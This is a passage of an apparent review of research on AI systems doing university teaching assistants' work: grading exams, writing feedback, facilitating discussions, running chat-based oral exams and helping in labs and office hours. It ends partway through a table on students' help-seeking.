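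Fine-tuning solved the problem. The researchers trained five small open-weight models on about 3,900 answers from both exams, along with the marks people had given. They used a cheap method called LoRA, which leaves the model's existing numbers alone and trains a small set of additional ones. They then tested the models on 322 students whose work was not in the training data, with these results:

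| | Computer vision exam | Machine learning exam |
|---|---|---|
| Human-human gap for these students | 2.83 | 5.19 |
| MAE of the five models before training | 4.06 to 7.99 | 4.66 to 12.30 |
| MAE of the five models after training | 1.75 to 2.01 | 3.29 to 3.53 |

By the third-grader test, the trained models were better than another human grader in nine of the ten combinations of model and exam, and equal to one in the tenth. After training, harsh instructions changed their MAE by at most 0.32 points. Large errors also became rare. Before training, the worst of the five models missed the human average by more than 10 points for 43 of the 114 computer vision students. Afterwards, no model did so for more than one student.

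But fine-tuning needs human grading. Two people had graded each of the 1,286 students in the training data. Models trained on only one of the exams also improved on the other, though much less. When trained only on the computer vision exam, they averaged an MAE of 5.36 on the machine learning exam, compared with 3.41 when trained on both. The method therefore suits a large course that sets similar exams every year and keeps its old marks. A new course would have to pay people to grade its exams before it could train a model.

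### Proofs and mathematics exams

A proof is harder to grade than a program, because students can take different routes and the grader must decide which steps a student may leave out. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested proof grading in a Princeton undergraduate course on economics and computing. The study used the hardest proof question from one assignment, a question with five subproblems that built on each other, and 30 randomly selected students' submissions. A graduate TA, an undergraduate TA and o3-mini (a small OpenAI model from early 2025) each graded every submission by choosing items from a rubric.

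When grading solution quality, the graduate and undergraduate TAs chose the same rubric item 87% of the time, while the model and the graduate TAs did so 67% of the time. On the last subproblem, the TAs agreed with each other 93% of the time but with the model only 33%. With 30 submissions, the overall gap is uncertain, but the gap on the last subproblem is far too large to be chance. Agreement on writing quality was higher, at 95% between the TAs and 82% between the model and the graduate TAs.

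When two TAs disagreed, one had often missed an error, whereas the model often found a real mistake but rated it major when the TA rated it minor. The model also took off marks when students skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes when they took a different approach from the reference solution. In linked subproblems, a grader also has to decide how much to deduct in later parts for an earlier error. The model was much less lenient than the TAs about this, even though it was given the earlier parts.

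Newer models are much better at mathematics, but the main problem here was that the model wasn't given the course's conventions. An instructor could write them into the rubric, but listing every step that students may omit would take time, and nobody has shown that this would close the gap.

The same model did better at feedback. Mahinpei and colleagues asked 13 other TAs who had worked on the course to rank comments without knowing who wrote them. The TAs could also rank the option of writing a new comment from scratch. Where both the graduate and the undergraduate TA had commented on an answer, the rankers put the model's comment first 28 times out of 81, the graduate's 25 times, the undergraduate's 15 times and starting from scratch 13 times. But they also put the model's comment last 23 times. They liked its detail when an answer had serious errors and found it long-winded when the answer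 was mostly right. Where neither TA had thought a comment necessary, the rankers preferred starting from scratch in 60 of 112 cases. A model can therefore explain a mistake usefully even if it is bad at deciding how many marks to deduct.

Newer models have not graded mathematics exams well either. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, gave 28 students' answers to a discrete mathematics exam to six versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The models graded too harshly under the first prompt, which required complete justification. A second prompt, with instructions to give credit for any valid idea, even in imperfect notation, lowered the average error of all six.

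Even so, the lowest MAE for the whole exam was 8.00 points, while the students' totals spanned only about 30. On individual questions, the models matched the human mark exactly at most 22% of the time on average. A lower MAE also didn't always mean a better ranking of students. The liberal prompt cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's MAE for the whole exam from 12.66 to 8.00, but the correlation between its totals and the human ones fell from 0.58 to 0.34.

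This study is weaker evidence against machine grading than it appears from the numbers. Only one person's marks served as the standard, so some of the error may be that person's. The researchers also hit file errors and usage limits, and had to split the exam data into three parts before Gemini 3.5 Flash gave acceptable output. A system that sent the model each answer separately might do better.

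### Short programs, commands and diagrams

*A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) found much less agreement than the KAUST results showed, so those results may not extend to all programming work. Jukiewicz had 18 models, all available in August 2025, grade 6,081 answers from four years of an introductory programming course for cognitive science students. Teachers had already marked each answer as correct (1 point), almost correct (0.5 points) or incorrect (0 points).

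He measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when graders always give the same mark. The version he used falls when one grader is harsher than the other. Researchers usually call values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.75 good. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, agreed most closely with the teachers, with an ICC of 0.470. GPT-5, a much more capable model, reached only 0.378.

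Some of this is because the models graded more strictly than the teachers. The teachers gave an average of 0.73 points per answer, while the models' averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.61, with Claude 3.5 Haiku the highest. The prompt also asked each model to solve the problem itself and compare its solution with the student's, without a reference solution or a rubric for distinguishing "almost correct" from "incorrect". The models may have judged the code well but applied those labels differently from the teachers.

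A better rubric helps. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,200 short answers containing Linux commands, each graded by three instructors. With a detailed rubric, Gemini 3.0 Pro had an ICC of 0.888 and almost no overall bias. That isn't strictly comparable with Jukiewicz's 0.470, because the two studies used different versions of the coefficient, but the difference is large. The rubric mattered more than which company's model was used. Agreement fell as the questions got harder, from commands that only display information to ones that manage several running programs.

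Diagrams follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy*, three TAs split the grading of 92 exam diagrams in which first-year students had modelled a company's software, and six open-weight models graded the same diagrams from a text description. The rubric had 40 criteria worth up to a point each. The best model matched the TA's score on 88.56% of the criteria, and its totals differed from the TA's by 3.22 points on average. The six models recognised most of the required components almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to between 55% and 60% on criteria about a component that appeared late in the exam text.

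Four of the six models agreed with the TA more closely on totals than on individual criteria, because extra points on one criterion offset missing points on another. These errors don't matter if only the total counts, but a student who reads the breakdown may see praise for a part that was wrong and lost marks for a part that was right. Since only one TA graded each diagram, the study can't show whether a second TA would have agreed with the first more closely than the models did.

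### Handwritten exams

Many exams are still on paper, and a system that first turns handwriting into text may lose diagrams, layout and crossed-out work. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) instead uses models that read the scanned pages directly. Its dataset has 485 answers in nine subjects from undergraduates at four institutions. The course examiner had marked each answer against separate criteria, and two more lecturers marked the 72 answers kept for testing.

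The lecturers and the examiner agreed only moderately, with an average weighted kappa of 0.551 between pairs. A small open-weight model, fine-tuned on 1,483 of the examiner's earlier marks, reached 0.727 with the examiner. The model had learned from those marks how the examiner applies the rubric, while the lecturers had only the rubric, so its higher score does not show that it grades better than a lecturer. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.599, which is a fairer comparison and still about as high as the agreement between people.

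Individual marks were less stable than these scores suggest. A model can give different replies to the same prompt because its output is partly random. With this randomness on, the researchers had three fine-tuned models grade everything five times, and between 50% and 64% of the criteria received different marks on different runs. Developers can make the marks repeatable by switching the randomness off, but the model then always chooses its most likely output, which hides how close the decision was. A student with a borderline mark could still have received a different one under an equally defensible setting.

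### Law essays

In law, human grades are themselves an unreliable standard for judging AI grading. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 people graded the same 15 beginners' law exams in Germany. On a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass, an exam's highest and lowest grades differed by 6.47 points on average.

Nagl and colleagues compared GPT-5.4-mini with human reviewers on 45 solutions to legal cases. Three reviewers graded each solution blind. The model's grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average and differed from it by 2.7 grade points on average. The reviewers' own highest and lowest grades were 5.2 points apart. The model and the reviewers agreed on which solutions passed much more often than chance (kappa of 0.60), but they still disagreed on some.

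The researchers also tested whether the model could replace a reviewer. On solutions people wrote, some with AI help, it did at least as well as three of the five reviewers, which met the test's threshold. With so few reviewers, though, the result could easily be luck. On solutions AI wrote, it failed the comparison with all five. That could matter in real courses, where some students hand in AI-written text. The researchers say they have not validated the system for grading students.

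A smaller study shows where such disagreements can come from. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded 15 answers to practice questions for the Thai bar exam. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models.

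Nearly all of that difference came from one question. Three answers to it reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive section of the law. The official rules give 0 or 1 point for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which range applies when a key citation is missing. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. On the other two questions, the examiners agreed with each other exactly as well as the models did.

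### Why agreement between models proves little

All three leading models flagged the missing citation and gave the contested Thai answers between 5.5 and 7 points. Of the 26 models, 22 scored close to the two generous examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. The rules allow both views, so the models' agreement does not show that the generous view is correct. If the bar council had intended the strict view, every model would have been wrong.

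Jukiewicz's programming study shows the same pattern on a larger scale. The 18 models agreed poorly with the teachers, but most had an ICC above 0.8 with the models' majority grade. Jukiewicz considers two explanations. The teachers may have been tired, inattentive or too kind, in which case the majority grade could be the better standard, or the models may share the same blind spots. The numbers alone don't show which is true, and the comparison with the majority is partly circular because each model's own grade counts towards it.

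Agreement between graders is good evidence that grades are correct only when the graders make their mistakes independently. If two graders each misjudge 10% of answers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misjudge only 1% of answers. Shared blind spots can raise that to 10%, at which point comparing their grades catches no mistakes. Language models learn from similar text and often receive the same prompt, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Human graders can share mistakes too, such as when a team learns the same wrong interpretation of a rubric. A second model can still catch random slips, but an instructor who wants to know whether the grading is right has to read a sample of the work.

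### Which work meets the human standard

On programming exams with a detailed rubric and a reference solution, AI models on average agree with human graders as well as another person would. At KAUST, the best models did at least this well, and on both exams models' marks differed from human marks by less than two human graders' marks differed from each other. Models probably come close to this standard on short technical answers when the question is simple and the rubric is good. In one study of handwritten answers, models agreed with an examiner about as well as other lecturers did, but the models were small and their marks on individual criteria were unstable. In diagrams, models can reliably check whether a student has included most of the required parts, but they can't yet reliably check the harder relationships between those parts.

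On current evidence, AI grading of proofs and open-ended mathematics does not meet the standard, although nobody has published a large test of the newest models with a second human grader. In law, a model agrees with human graders about as closely as they agree with each other. That reflects how widely legal graders differ more than how well the model grades, and a university that wants fair marks should not be satisfied with it.

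Models grade best when the instructor has written down the whole standard, and worst when graders rely on shared, unwritten conventions, such as which steps a student may skip. TAs often settle these questions while grading or in a meeting about difficult cases. Without TAs, the instructor would have to anticipate the questions and answer them in the rubric.

Full automation also depends on how bad the worst errors are. The fine-tuned KAUST models made very few errors of more than 10 points, but the published comparison doesn't include how often two human graders differed by that much. These results also don't rule out that a model marks some groups of students unfairly or that a student could trick it. The law may limit what a university can leave to a machine. Habibullah and colleagues, whose results are the most favourable to machine grading, still believe that important grades require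 human oversight.

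## Writing feedback on students' work

To write a useful comment, a TA or a model has to work out what the student misunderstood, which isn't always obvious from the incorrect sentence. Good feedback also leaves out some corrections, because a student who gets twelve may fix only the easy ones. It leaves out the answer too, so that the student still has something to work out. These skills differ from marking, which is why the model that graded proofs badly at Princeton could still write useful comments on them.

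### A weak comment and a useful one

Suppose a first-year economics student hands in this paragraph:

> A frost in Brazil destroyed part of the coffee harvest, so the price of coffee went up. Because coffee was now more expensive, demand for it fell. This fall in demand pushed the price back down to where it started.

People do buy less coffee at the higher price, but they would buy as much as before if the price dropped again. Economists say that the quantity demanded has fallen while demand has stayed the same, so nothing pushes the price back to where it started. A weak comment might read:

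> You used a real-world example well! Your analysis could go deeper, though. You could define your key terms, explain the effect on demand more clearly and improve the flow between sentences.

All of this is reasonable advice, but it would fit almost any economics essay, and the student could follow it and keep the mistake. This comment is more useful:

> You're right that the frost raised the price. Now check your last sentence by drawing the supply and demand curves before and after the frost. Which curve did the frost move? Did anything move the other one?

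Good feedback shows the student where the reasoning fails and how to find the error, without saying what the error is. Naming the right term would be quicker, but the student could paste it in without understanding it. Human TAs sometimes name the term anyway. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an economics course at the University of Michigan, in which a TA told a student that a policy would reduce the quantity of water demanded but not the demand. Another TA, who had AI suggestions available, responded to the same mistake by asking the student to explain the difference and suggesting a graph.

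### Setting up essay feedback

Without guidance, an LLM tends to write vague comments that would suit many essays. The OECD chapter describes how the JeepyTA team tries to prevent this:

1. The instructor supplies the rubric, so that the software comments on the aims of the assignment as well as on grammar and structure. For example, it might check whether an essay spells out the limitations of the solution it proposes.
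2. For some courses, the team adds comments that staff wrote in earlier years, along with the anonymised essays. The model imitates their structure, level of detail and priorities but does not take facts from the old essays.
3. The team tries the system on sample essays before students use it.
4. The instructor reviews the results, and the team revises the prompt. This can catch errors that the model has picked up from the web, where some technical points are more often wrong than right.

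As with grading, the rubric has to spell out what TAs already know from the course. One rubric item at Michigan required "a thorough welfare analysis". The TAs knew which parts the class had covered, but a model might have accepted an essay that discussed only one of them. Lu and colleagues changed the item to say that students must explain why deadweight loss (the benefit lost when a policy distorts a market) exists and mention that it is large. They refined the system with two instructors over two semesters. That effort makes sense for a large course with similar essays every year but would be hard to justify for a seminar of 15.

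After JeepyTA began commenting on drafts in one course, the share of students who got an A or A+ on the final version rose from 64% to 95%. An independent grader gave the marks, but the two figures come from different semesters, so the students or the teaching may also have differed. A randomised experiment avoids this problem.

### The Princeton experiment

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment from an upper-level machine learning course at Princeton in autumn 2025. The TAs had to grade every answer but could choose whether to comment, and in earlier years they rarely did. Eleven TAs and 88 students took part over four homework assignments.

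After grading an answer, the TA clicked a button. For about half of the answers, a draft comment from o4-mini then appeared, which the TA could send, edit or ignore. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups for each assignment and alternated which group's answers came with drafts from one question to the next. A single TA graded all the answers to a question, so differences between TAs could not distort the comparison. These were the results for 2,828 answers:

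| | No draft | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that received a comment | 21.7% | 32.5% |
| Answers with mistakes that received a comment | 64.9% | 83.7% |
| Average comment length, counting no comment as zero | 25 characters | 65 characters |
| Students' rating of usefulness, out of 5 | 3.47 | 3.48 |
| Average time in the feedback stage, per answer | 3.8 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

The researchers compared answers to the same question and estimated that seeing a draft made TAs 10.8 percentage points more likely to comment and added about 10.6 seconds to the feedback stage. The usefulness ratings cover only the 468 comments that students chose to rate. Three course experts also compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which TAs had seen a draft. They preferred the comment from the TA who had seen a draft in 65 pairs and the other comment in 4. The preference was usually slight, and the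 usual reason was that the comment was more specific.

The AI therefore produced more feedback without saving labour. TAs still had to check that each draft comment identified a real mistake, and they often reworded it. The extra time averaged only about 100 seconds per additional comment, which is worthwhile if the comment is useful.

The time figures are less certain than the rise in comments. Drafts added just under 6 seconds per answer on three of the four assignments and about 25 seconds on the other, probably because of a few very long pauses. Timing started only when the TA clicked to confirm that grading was finished. Without a draft, the average comment was about 116 characters long and took 8 seconds, which is faster than most people can type. TAs had probably written many of these comments while grading, so the drafts may have saved some writing time that the experiment did not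 record.

TAs commented less as the term went on, even when they had software-written drafts to work from. Between the first and last assignments, the share of answers with a comment fell from 40% to 8% without drafts and from 50% to 21% with them. One TA stopped reading the drafts near the end of term to finish grading. Over the whole course, only about 250 of the 1,410 drafts reached a student in any form, whereas software working alone would have sent them all. Most of the answers were correct, and TAs often saw no reason to comment on those.

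At Michigan, where TAs had to comment on every essay, AI suggestions didn't save time either. TAs who saw them wrote 286 words of feedback per essay, compared with 157 for those who didn't, and their students' revisions scored about 5 percentage points higher (half a standard deviation). However, GPT-4o both made the suggestions and scored the revisions, using the same method, so part of the gain may reflect students meeting GPT-4o's criteria. On a later test graded by people, the two groups of students did about equally well.

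### Comments sent straight to students

With full automation, students would get AI feedback that no TA had checked. A trial at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, described in the OECD chapter, tested this in an introductory programming course. Students who were stuck got comments from a TA, from GPT-4 Turbo after a TA's review, or from GPT-4 Turbo with no review. They often liked the AI's detailed explanations, but neither kind of AI comment made them significantly more likely to finish the assignment. In many cases, TAs working alone helped students solve the problem faster, with shorter comments that pointed to the next step. Some TAs assigned to review the AI's comments passed them on without correcting all the errors.

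AI did better at the University of Padua. *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education* (Grion, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 47 groups of trainee primary teachers to receive comments on a project from o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 or two expert instructors. The AI comments apparently went out unedited, and the students did not know who or what had written theirs. The average project score rose from 23.8 to 27.7 out of 30, with no significant difference between the three sources. Matching experts is a higher standard than matching TAs, but 91% of the groups ended with at least 27 points, which left little room for one source to do better than another. Every group also received comments, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement the comments caused.

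Other comparisons have produced different results. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) summarises a study by Er and colleagues in a Java course, where students improved their assignments more after an instructor's comments than after GPT-4's, although they didn't know which they had received. The paper also reports that a meta-analysis, *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025), found no significant overall difference in students' performance between AI and human comments, but large differences between studies. Because the results varied so much, the average is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular course.

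There is less evidence that AI comments improve later work. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reviews a trial by Pankiewicz and Baker in which students who had practised with GPT comments later took a test without them. They finished faster than other students but scored no higher. In another trial, by Zhou and colleagues, almost all the benefits disappeared once the AI comments stopped. A meta-analysis of writing studies, *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), found no significant effect of ChatGPT comments, and found that automated feedback in general improved writing on new tasks only slightly.

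*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent deployment, in a web development course at Aalto University in Finland, where AI hints went straight to students after they submitted faulty code. The hints came from o3-mini, then GPT-5-mini and finally, for a few weeks in summer 2026, GPT-5.5. In several comparisons, students did better on an exercise after a hint than after the usual automatic test results alone. But the longer the hint, the less likely the next submission was to be correct, and students who had received hints were less likely to solve the related part of the final project. Neither of these last two results shows that the hints did harm, because a complicated mistake probably needs a longer explanation, and students who make more mistakes receive more hints. The students who received hints also already differed from the others on parts of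 the project they had started before their first hint.

### Knowing that a machine wrote it

Students often think less of a comment once they know that AI wrote it, mainly because it seems less sincere. Vu and colleagues describe an experiment by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students rated AI comments before and after learning the source. The ratings fell, most of all for genuineness. However, another pair of studies found that students trusted feedback more when it was labeled as AI-written.

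In an experiment, Vu and colleagues gave 27 programming students two text-based tutoring sessions, one supposedly with a person and one with an AI, but the same person wrote the replies in both. The students saw few differences in how useful the feedback was. In interviews, though, many doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found the supposed AI's praise artificial. Believing the tutor was human made some students work harder and made others anxious about mistakes or about asking too many questions. With so few students, none of the differences in questionnaire scores was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several at once.

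Telling students that a computer wrote a comment may change how they feel about it without changing what they do with it. In a 2009 experiment by Lipnevich and Smith, telling students that a computer had written the comments on their essays had little effect on how well they then did, though a follow-up found that some students dismissed the computer's praise as automatic. Students can't always identify the source without being told. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026) reports that students in a writing course identified AI and human comments every time, but in another setting they recognised LLM comments only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. The nine students interviewed at Princeton generally couldn't tell which comments had started as AI drafts, but all of them wanted a person to stay involved.

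Many students don't read automatic feedback. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,900 university students automatic grammar comments, most written by GPT-4o, on their English essays. Half of the students never opened the comments. Those who did rarely rated them, but 92% of the ratings they gave were positive. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) studied 283 Estonian students who were required to get AI comments on their essays and assess them. The students found the comments unhelpful about a tenth of the time, and more often towards the end of the semester.

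### Whether a person has to read each comment

The best argument for fully automating feedback is that many students would otherwise get none. Without draft comments to work from, Princeton's TAs wrote nothing on 35% of the answers with mistakes, and by the last assignment they wrote nothing on 92% of all answers. Feedback also has lower stakes than grading.

The objection that AI comments are too long is probably the easiest to address. The Princeton prompt asked for two or three sentences on an answer with mistakes and one on a correct answer. A system could also send no comment when it finds no mistakes.

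Wrong advice is more serious. Experienced teachers judged 4% to 8% of the comments from Coyne and colleagues' two LLM systems factually incorrect. At Michigan, GPT-4o disagreed with a human expert on 15% of decisions about whether an essay met a rubric item, or about five of the 35 items per essay. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did only about one percentage point better. Some of these disagreements may be the expert's mistakes or matters of opinion, but a student who is told that a sound argument is missing something may weaken it. Unless staff read the comments, they won't notice such errors or see that the comments treat some groups of students differently.

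Software also lacks background on the student. Developers could partly solve this by giving the model the student's earlier work and comments, so that it can identify repeated mistakes. It would still miss that a student who usually writes well has had a bad month, or that another gives up after criticism, unless somebody had written that down.

Sending short AI comments without human review is already reasonable for practice exercises and early drafts that would otherwise get no comment, provided the instructor has tested the system and students can ask a person about a doubtful comment. It is harder to justify when students use the comments to revise work for a grade, since bad advice can then lower their marks. Unfortunately, that is also where automation could save the most work. Princeton's TAs wrote so few comments that automating all of them would have freed little of their time, while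 Michigan's TAs had to comment on hundreds of essays whose final versions counted towards students' grades.

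## Leading sections, labs and office hours

In a section, lab or office hour, a TA has to decide how to respond within seconds, often from information that nobody has written down, whereas a TA commenting on an essay can reread it first.

### Running a discussion

In a section on Hobbes, one student has talked for five minutes, another has misread the key passage, and a third has done the reading but is staring at the table. The TA has to decide whether to correct the misreading or let a classmate do it, whether the quiet student would welcome a question, and whether a silence means students are thinking or lost. Some TAs do this much better than others. Dolan credits the lively discussion in one Harvard course to its teaching staff, nearly all of whom had been educators or were studying education.

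Software can lead a discussion in a text chat, an idea Boston University suggested to its teaching staff in 2024. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and a group could identify the right candidate only by combining them. In two thirds of the groups, a program checked the chat every ten seconds. After each new message, GPT-5 scored three possible moves from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for a neglected option. If the best score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message, and the program sent it unless somebody had posted in the meantime.

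Fifteen of 46 three-person groups chose the right candidate without AI, compared with 26 of 46 with it, whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. GPT-5 did not have the right answer, so it could help only by improving the discussion. But a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and AI also made unanimous votes more likely. Part of the gain may therefore have come from persuading a last dissenter, which matters less in a seminar than on a hiring committee.

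*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit. In the study, 879 people in groups of three divided money among charities, and AI facilitation did not significantly improve agreement. Participants preferred having the AI, mainly because it seemed inclusive, but transcripts showed that participation was no more equal with it. The AI also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. An instructor who relied on students' opinions of an AI discussion leader could miss both problems.

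AI models also tend to interrupt. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, showed excerpts from real discussions to experts in computational social science and to six open-weight models, and asked whether they would step in. The experts usually chose not to, while the models stepped in too readily. In a class, this could discourage students from answering each other, because they would expect the leader to fill every pause.

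AI is better at keeping order. Participants in *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) said that an AI facilitator managed turn-taking and kept their discussion on schedule. AI may be much worse at handling an argument, since *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites research in which AI agents systematically missed the dynamics of conflict. Neither Córdova and colleagues nor Parisi and colleagues compared AI with a human facilitator, so their experiments can show only whether AI is better than no facilitator. Leading three strangers in a text chat is also much easier than leading 20 classmates who talk over one another.

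### An oral exam by chat

Questioning one student is simpler because there is only one person to follow. An oral examiner can ask what a vague answer meant, but oral exams take time. In one case, examining 40 students took 20 hours. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a typed alternative at the University of Illinois that uses two AI agents, both running on GPT-5.2.

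One agent, the interviewer, talks to the student, while another, the evaluator, grades without appearing in the chat. After each student message, the evaluator compares the whole conversation with the rubric and the reference answer, updates its record of what the student has shown, and tells the interviewer what to do next, such as asking for more detail. The interviewer then writes the question without access to the rubric or the reference answer, so a student should not be able to trick it into revealing them.

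The grade depends on how much help the student needed. Suppose the exam asks how the Turing test works, and a full answer must name the three participants: an interrogator, a human and a machine. A student who names them after a general question about the test's structure meets the criterion, while one who names them only when the interviewer asks who takes part meets it partially. The evaluator combines such judgements into one of four grades, from excellent to unsatisfactory.

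Challen and Zilles first tried the system on 11 simulated students, some of whom tried to cheat. These tests covered a made-up scientific procedure, because an AI model playing an ignorant student might reveal what it knew about the Turing test. After some revisions, all 11 received the intended grades. In spring 2026, students in a small AI literacy course made 41 evaluated attempts, which did not count towards their grades. A typical attempt cost 27 cents. One attempt received no grade because of a technical failure, and 20 of the other 40 received the top grade.

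After the term, the researchers had Claude Fable 5, a model from a different company, grade the transcripts again under the same rules. It matched the original grade only 35% of the time but was within one grade level 80% of the time. It was much harsher, giving just two top grades.

To test whether the two models simply had different standards, Challen and Zilles had GPT-5.2 re-grade the finished transcripts. Its new grades exactly matched Claude's 65% of the time, but matched the grades it gave during the conversations only about a third of the time. The way of grading made more difference than the choice of model. The live evaluator built up its grade turn by turn and took off too little for ideas that the interviewer's detailed questions had drawn out. A grader reading the whole transcript could see more easily who had introduced each idea.

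The fault appeared again with another simulated student, who knew everything but volunteered nothing. The live system rated this student excellent, but the grade based on the finished transcript was "needs improvement". Challen and Zilles now plan to take the official grade from a second reading and use the live grades only to steer the conversation.

The comparison doesn't show which grades were right. When the two researchers graded ten of the transcripts, they agreed exactly on six and were two levels apart on one. The AI graders were about as consistent with each other as the two humans were, but ten transcripts are too few to be conclusive. The system also stayed too generous all term because the instructor read none of the transcripts until the term ended.

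### Supervising a laboratory

A TA supervising a chemistry lab has to explain the procedure and keep the room safe. Students may need to know why the solution turns pink, why they should add the last drops slowly or what might have caused an odd result. An AI TA with access to the lab manual could do much of this explaining, though it would make the same kinds of errors as in its other answers. It would probably be less reliable when a student sends a photo of the apparatus, since current models still misread images more often than text.

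Lab safety depends on noticing problems that no student has asked about. The TA sees goggles pushed up on a forehead, smells gas, or stops someone about to pour waste into the wrong container. A camera system might detect the missing goggles, but somebody still has to turn off the gas, take a student to the eyewash station and decide whether to clear the room. Robots already do repetitive work in factories and some research laboratories, where engineers can arrange the space around them. But a teaching lab is small and full of beginners who make different mistakes, and someone would also have to supervise any robot moving among them.

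Computing labs have few physical hazards, so AI could take over more of the work there. In *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026), one student argued that AI was more efficient than TAs at fixing code, because TAs don't have time to work through all of it. But most students found TAs and instructors very helpful, especially for checking their models. Computational Complexity rates AI's answers to course questions highly but counts labs and discussion sections among the work that TAs still do.

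### Helping a student in person

In office hours, a TA can watch a student work. Suppose a student says that she doesn't understand integration by parts, then starts an example and drops a minus sign in the second line. The TA sees that her problem is algebra. An AI TA usually starts from the student's description, which here would lead it to explain integration by parts instead. It could find the missing sign in a photo of her work, but she would have to realise that the work was worth showing.

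Some evidence suggests that live human help helps students persist. *TeachNow* (2024) describes an experiment in a very large online course, where teachers offered one-to-one help to some learners but not to a randomly chosen group. Learners who had a single session progressed 40% further than similar learners in the other group, and fewer of them dropped out. Those who accepted may have been more motivated, and the comparison group had no live help, so the experiment can't show that a person does better than AI.

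People may also help students feel that they belong. *Teaching AI Interactively* (Reddig, Crutcher and Moon, 2026) describes a Georgia Tech course that replaced lectures with games and group programming. Students reported higher attendance, and in interviews they said it felt safe to ask questions and easy to get help because the instructor and TAs were constantly in the room. The new format may explain these results better than the TAs do. The class was also much smaller than the comparison class, and only about a quarter of students answered the survey.

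A TA can also be a role model, as someone a few years ahead on the same path. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing students in 2024 and warned in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* that students who rely on AI may miss out on mentors and on learning the unwritten rules of university. An AI TA can list those rules if someone has written them down, but it has no experience of its own to share with a student who fails the course.

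AI has the advantage when students are reluctant to ask, as many at KAIST were. Some of the physics students turned to AI because they didn't want to pester TAs. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) also found that students felt anxious about the usual ways of getting help. TAs may not realise they contribute to this reluctance. At Virginia Tech, Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* that some TAs were surprised to read in students' assignments that students found them intimidating.

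Human help is also often unavailable. *Implementation of Split Deadlines in a Large CS1 Course* (2026) reports long waits and overcrowded office hours before deadlines. Hwang (2026), in *At Harvard, Communication Should Be on the Syllabus*, complains of unanswered emails and office hours cancelled without notice, although Harvard requires all teaching staff to hold them weekly. She wrote during a graduate workers' strike, which had made matters worse.

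### Noticing distress and suspected cheating

A TA who sees the same 20 students every week may notice that one of them looks exhausted and has stopped talking, and then has to decide whether to ask what is wrong, tell the instructor or suggest counselling. Software can track missed deadlines more reliably than a busy TA, and it can pass on a message that mentions a crisis. Some students may also tell a chatbot, which is available at any hour, what they would hide from a person. But a student who has gone silent sends no messages, and a record of absences doesn't show whether the cause is flu or depression. TAs miss such cases too, especially in large classes. Even if software detects every case, a course without TAs needs someone else to talk to the student.

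Cheating can also come to light in conversation. In *To Police or to Guide* (2026), a study of computing instructors, one instructor reports that fewer students come to office hours but more of them bring code they can't explain. A TA can point to a line and ask what it does, and an AI examiner can do the same by chat. One of the AI graders at Illinois flagged, without being asked, that a student's casual messages didn't match the student's polished answers. Such a mismatch justifies suspicion but isn't proof, so somebody has to hear the student's side before making an accusation.

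This creates a conflict within the TA's job, because students who fear being caught may stop asking for help. Instructors in *To Police or to Guide* suspected that shame about using AI kept some students away, and seven of the 17 students Hou and colleagues interviewed mentioned shame or stigma. In autumn 2025, Virginia Tech's course dealt with this by letting students use AI if they declared it and giving supervised tests more weight. Students' average rating of how much the instructor cared rose from 4.7 out of 6 a year earlier to 5.3, although the course had also started allowing test retakes.

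### Where students now go for help

Virginia Tech's records give an unusually clear picture of how students' habits have changed. Dividing the totals by enrolment gives these figures for its second programming course:

| Semester | Students | Forum posts per student | Office-hour visits per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 433 | 1.9 | no data |
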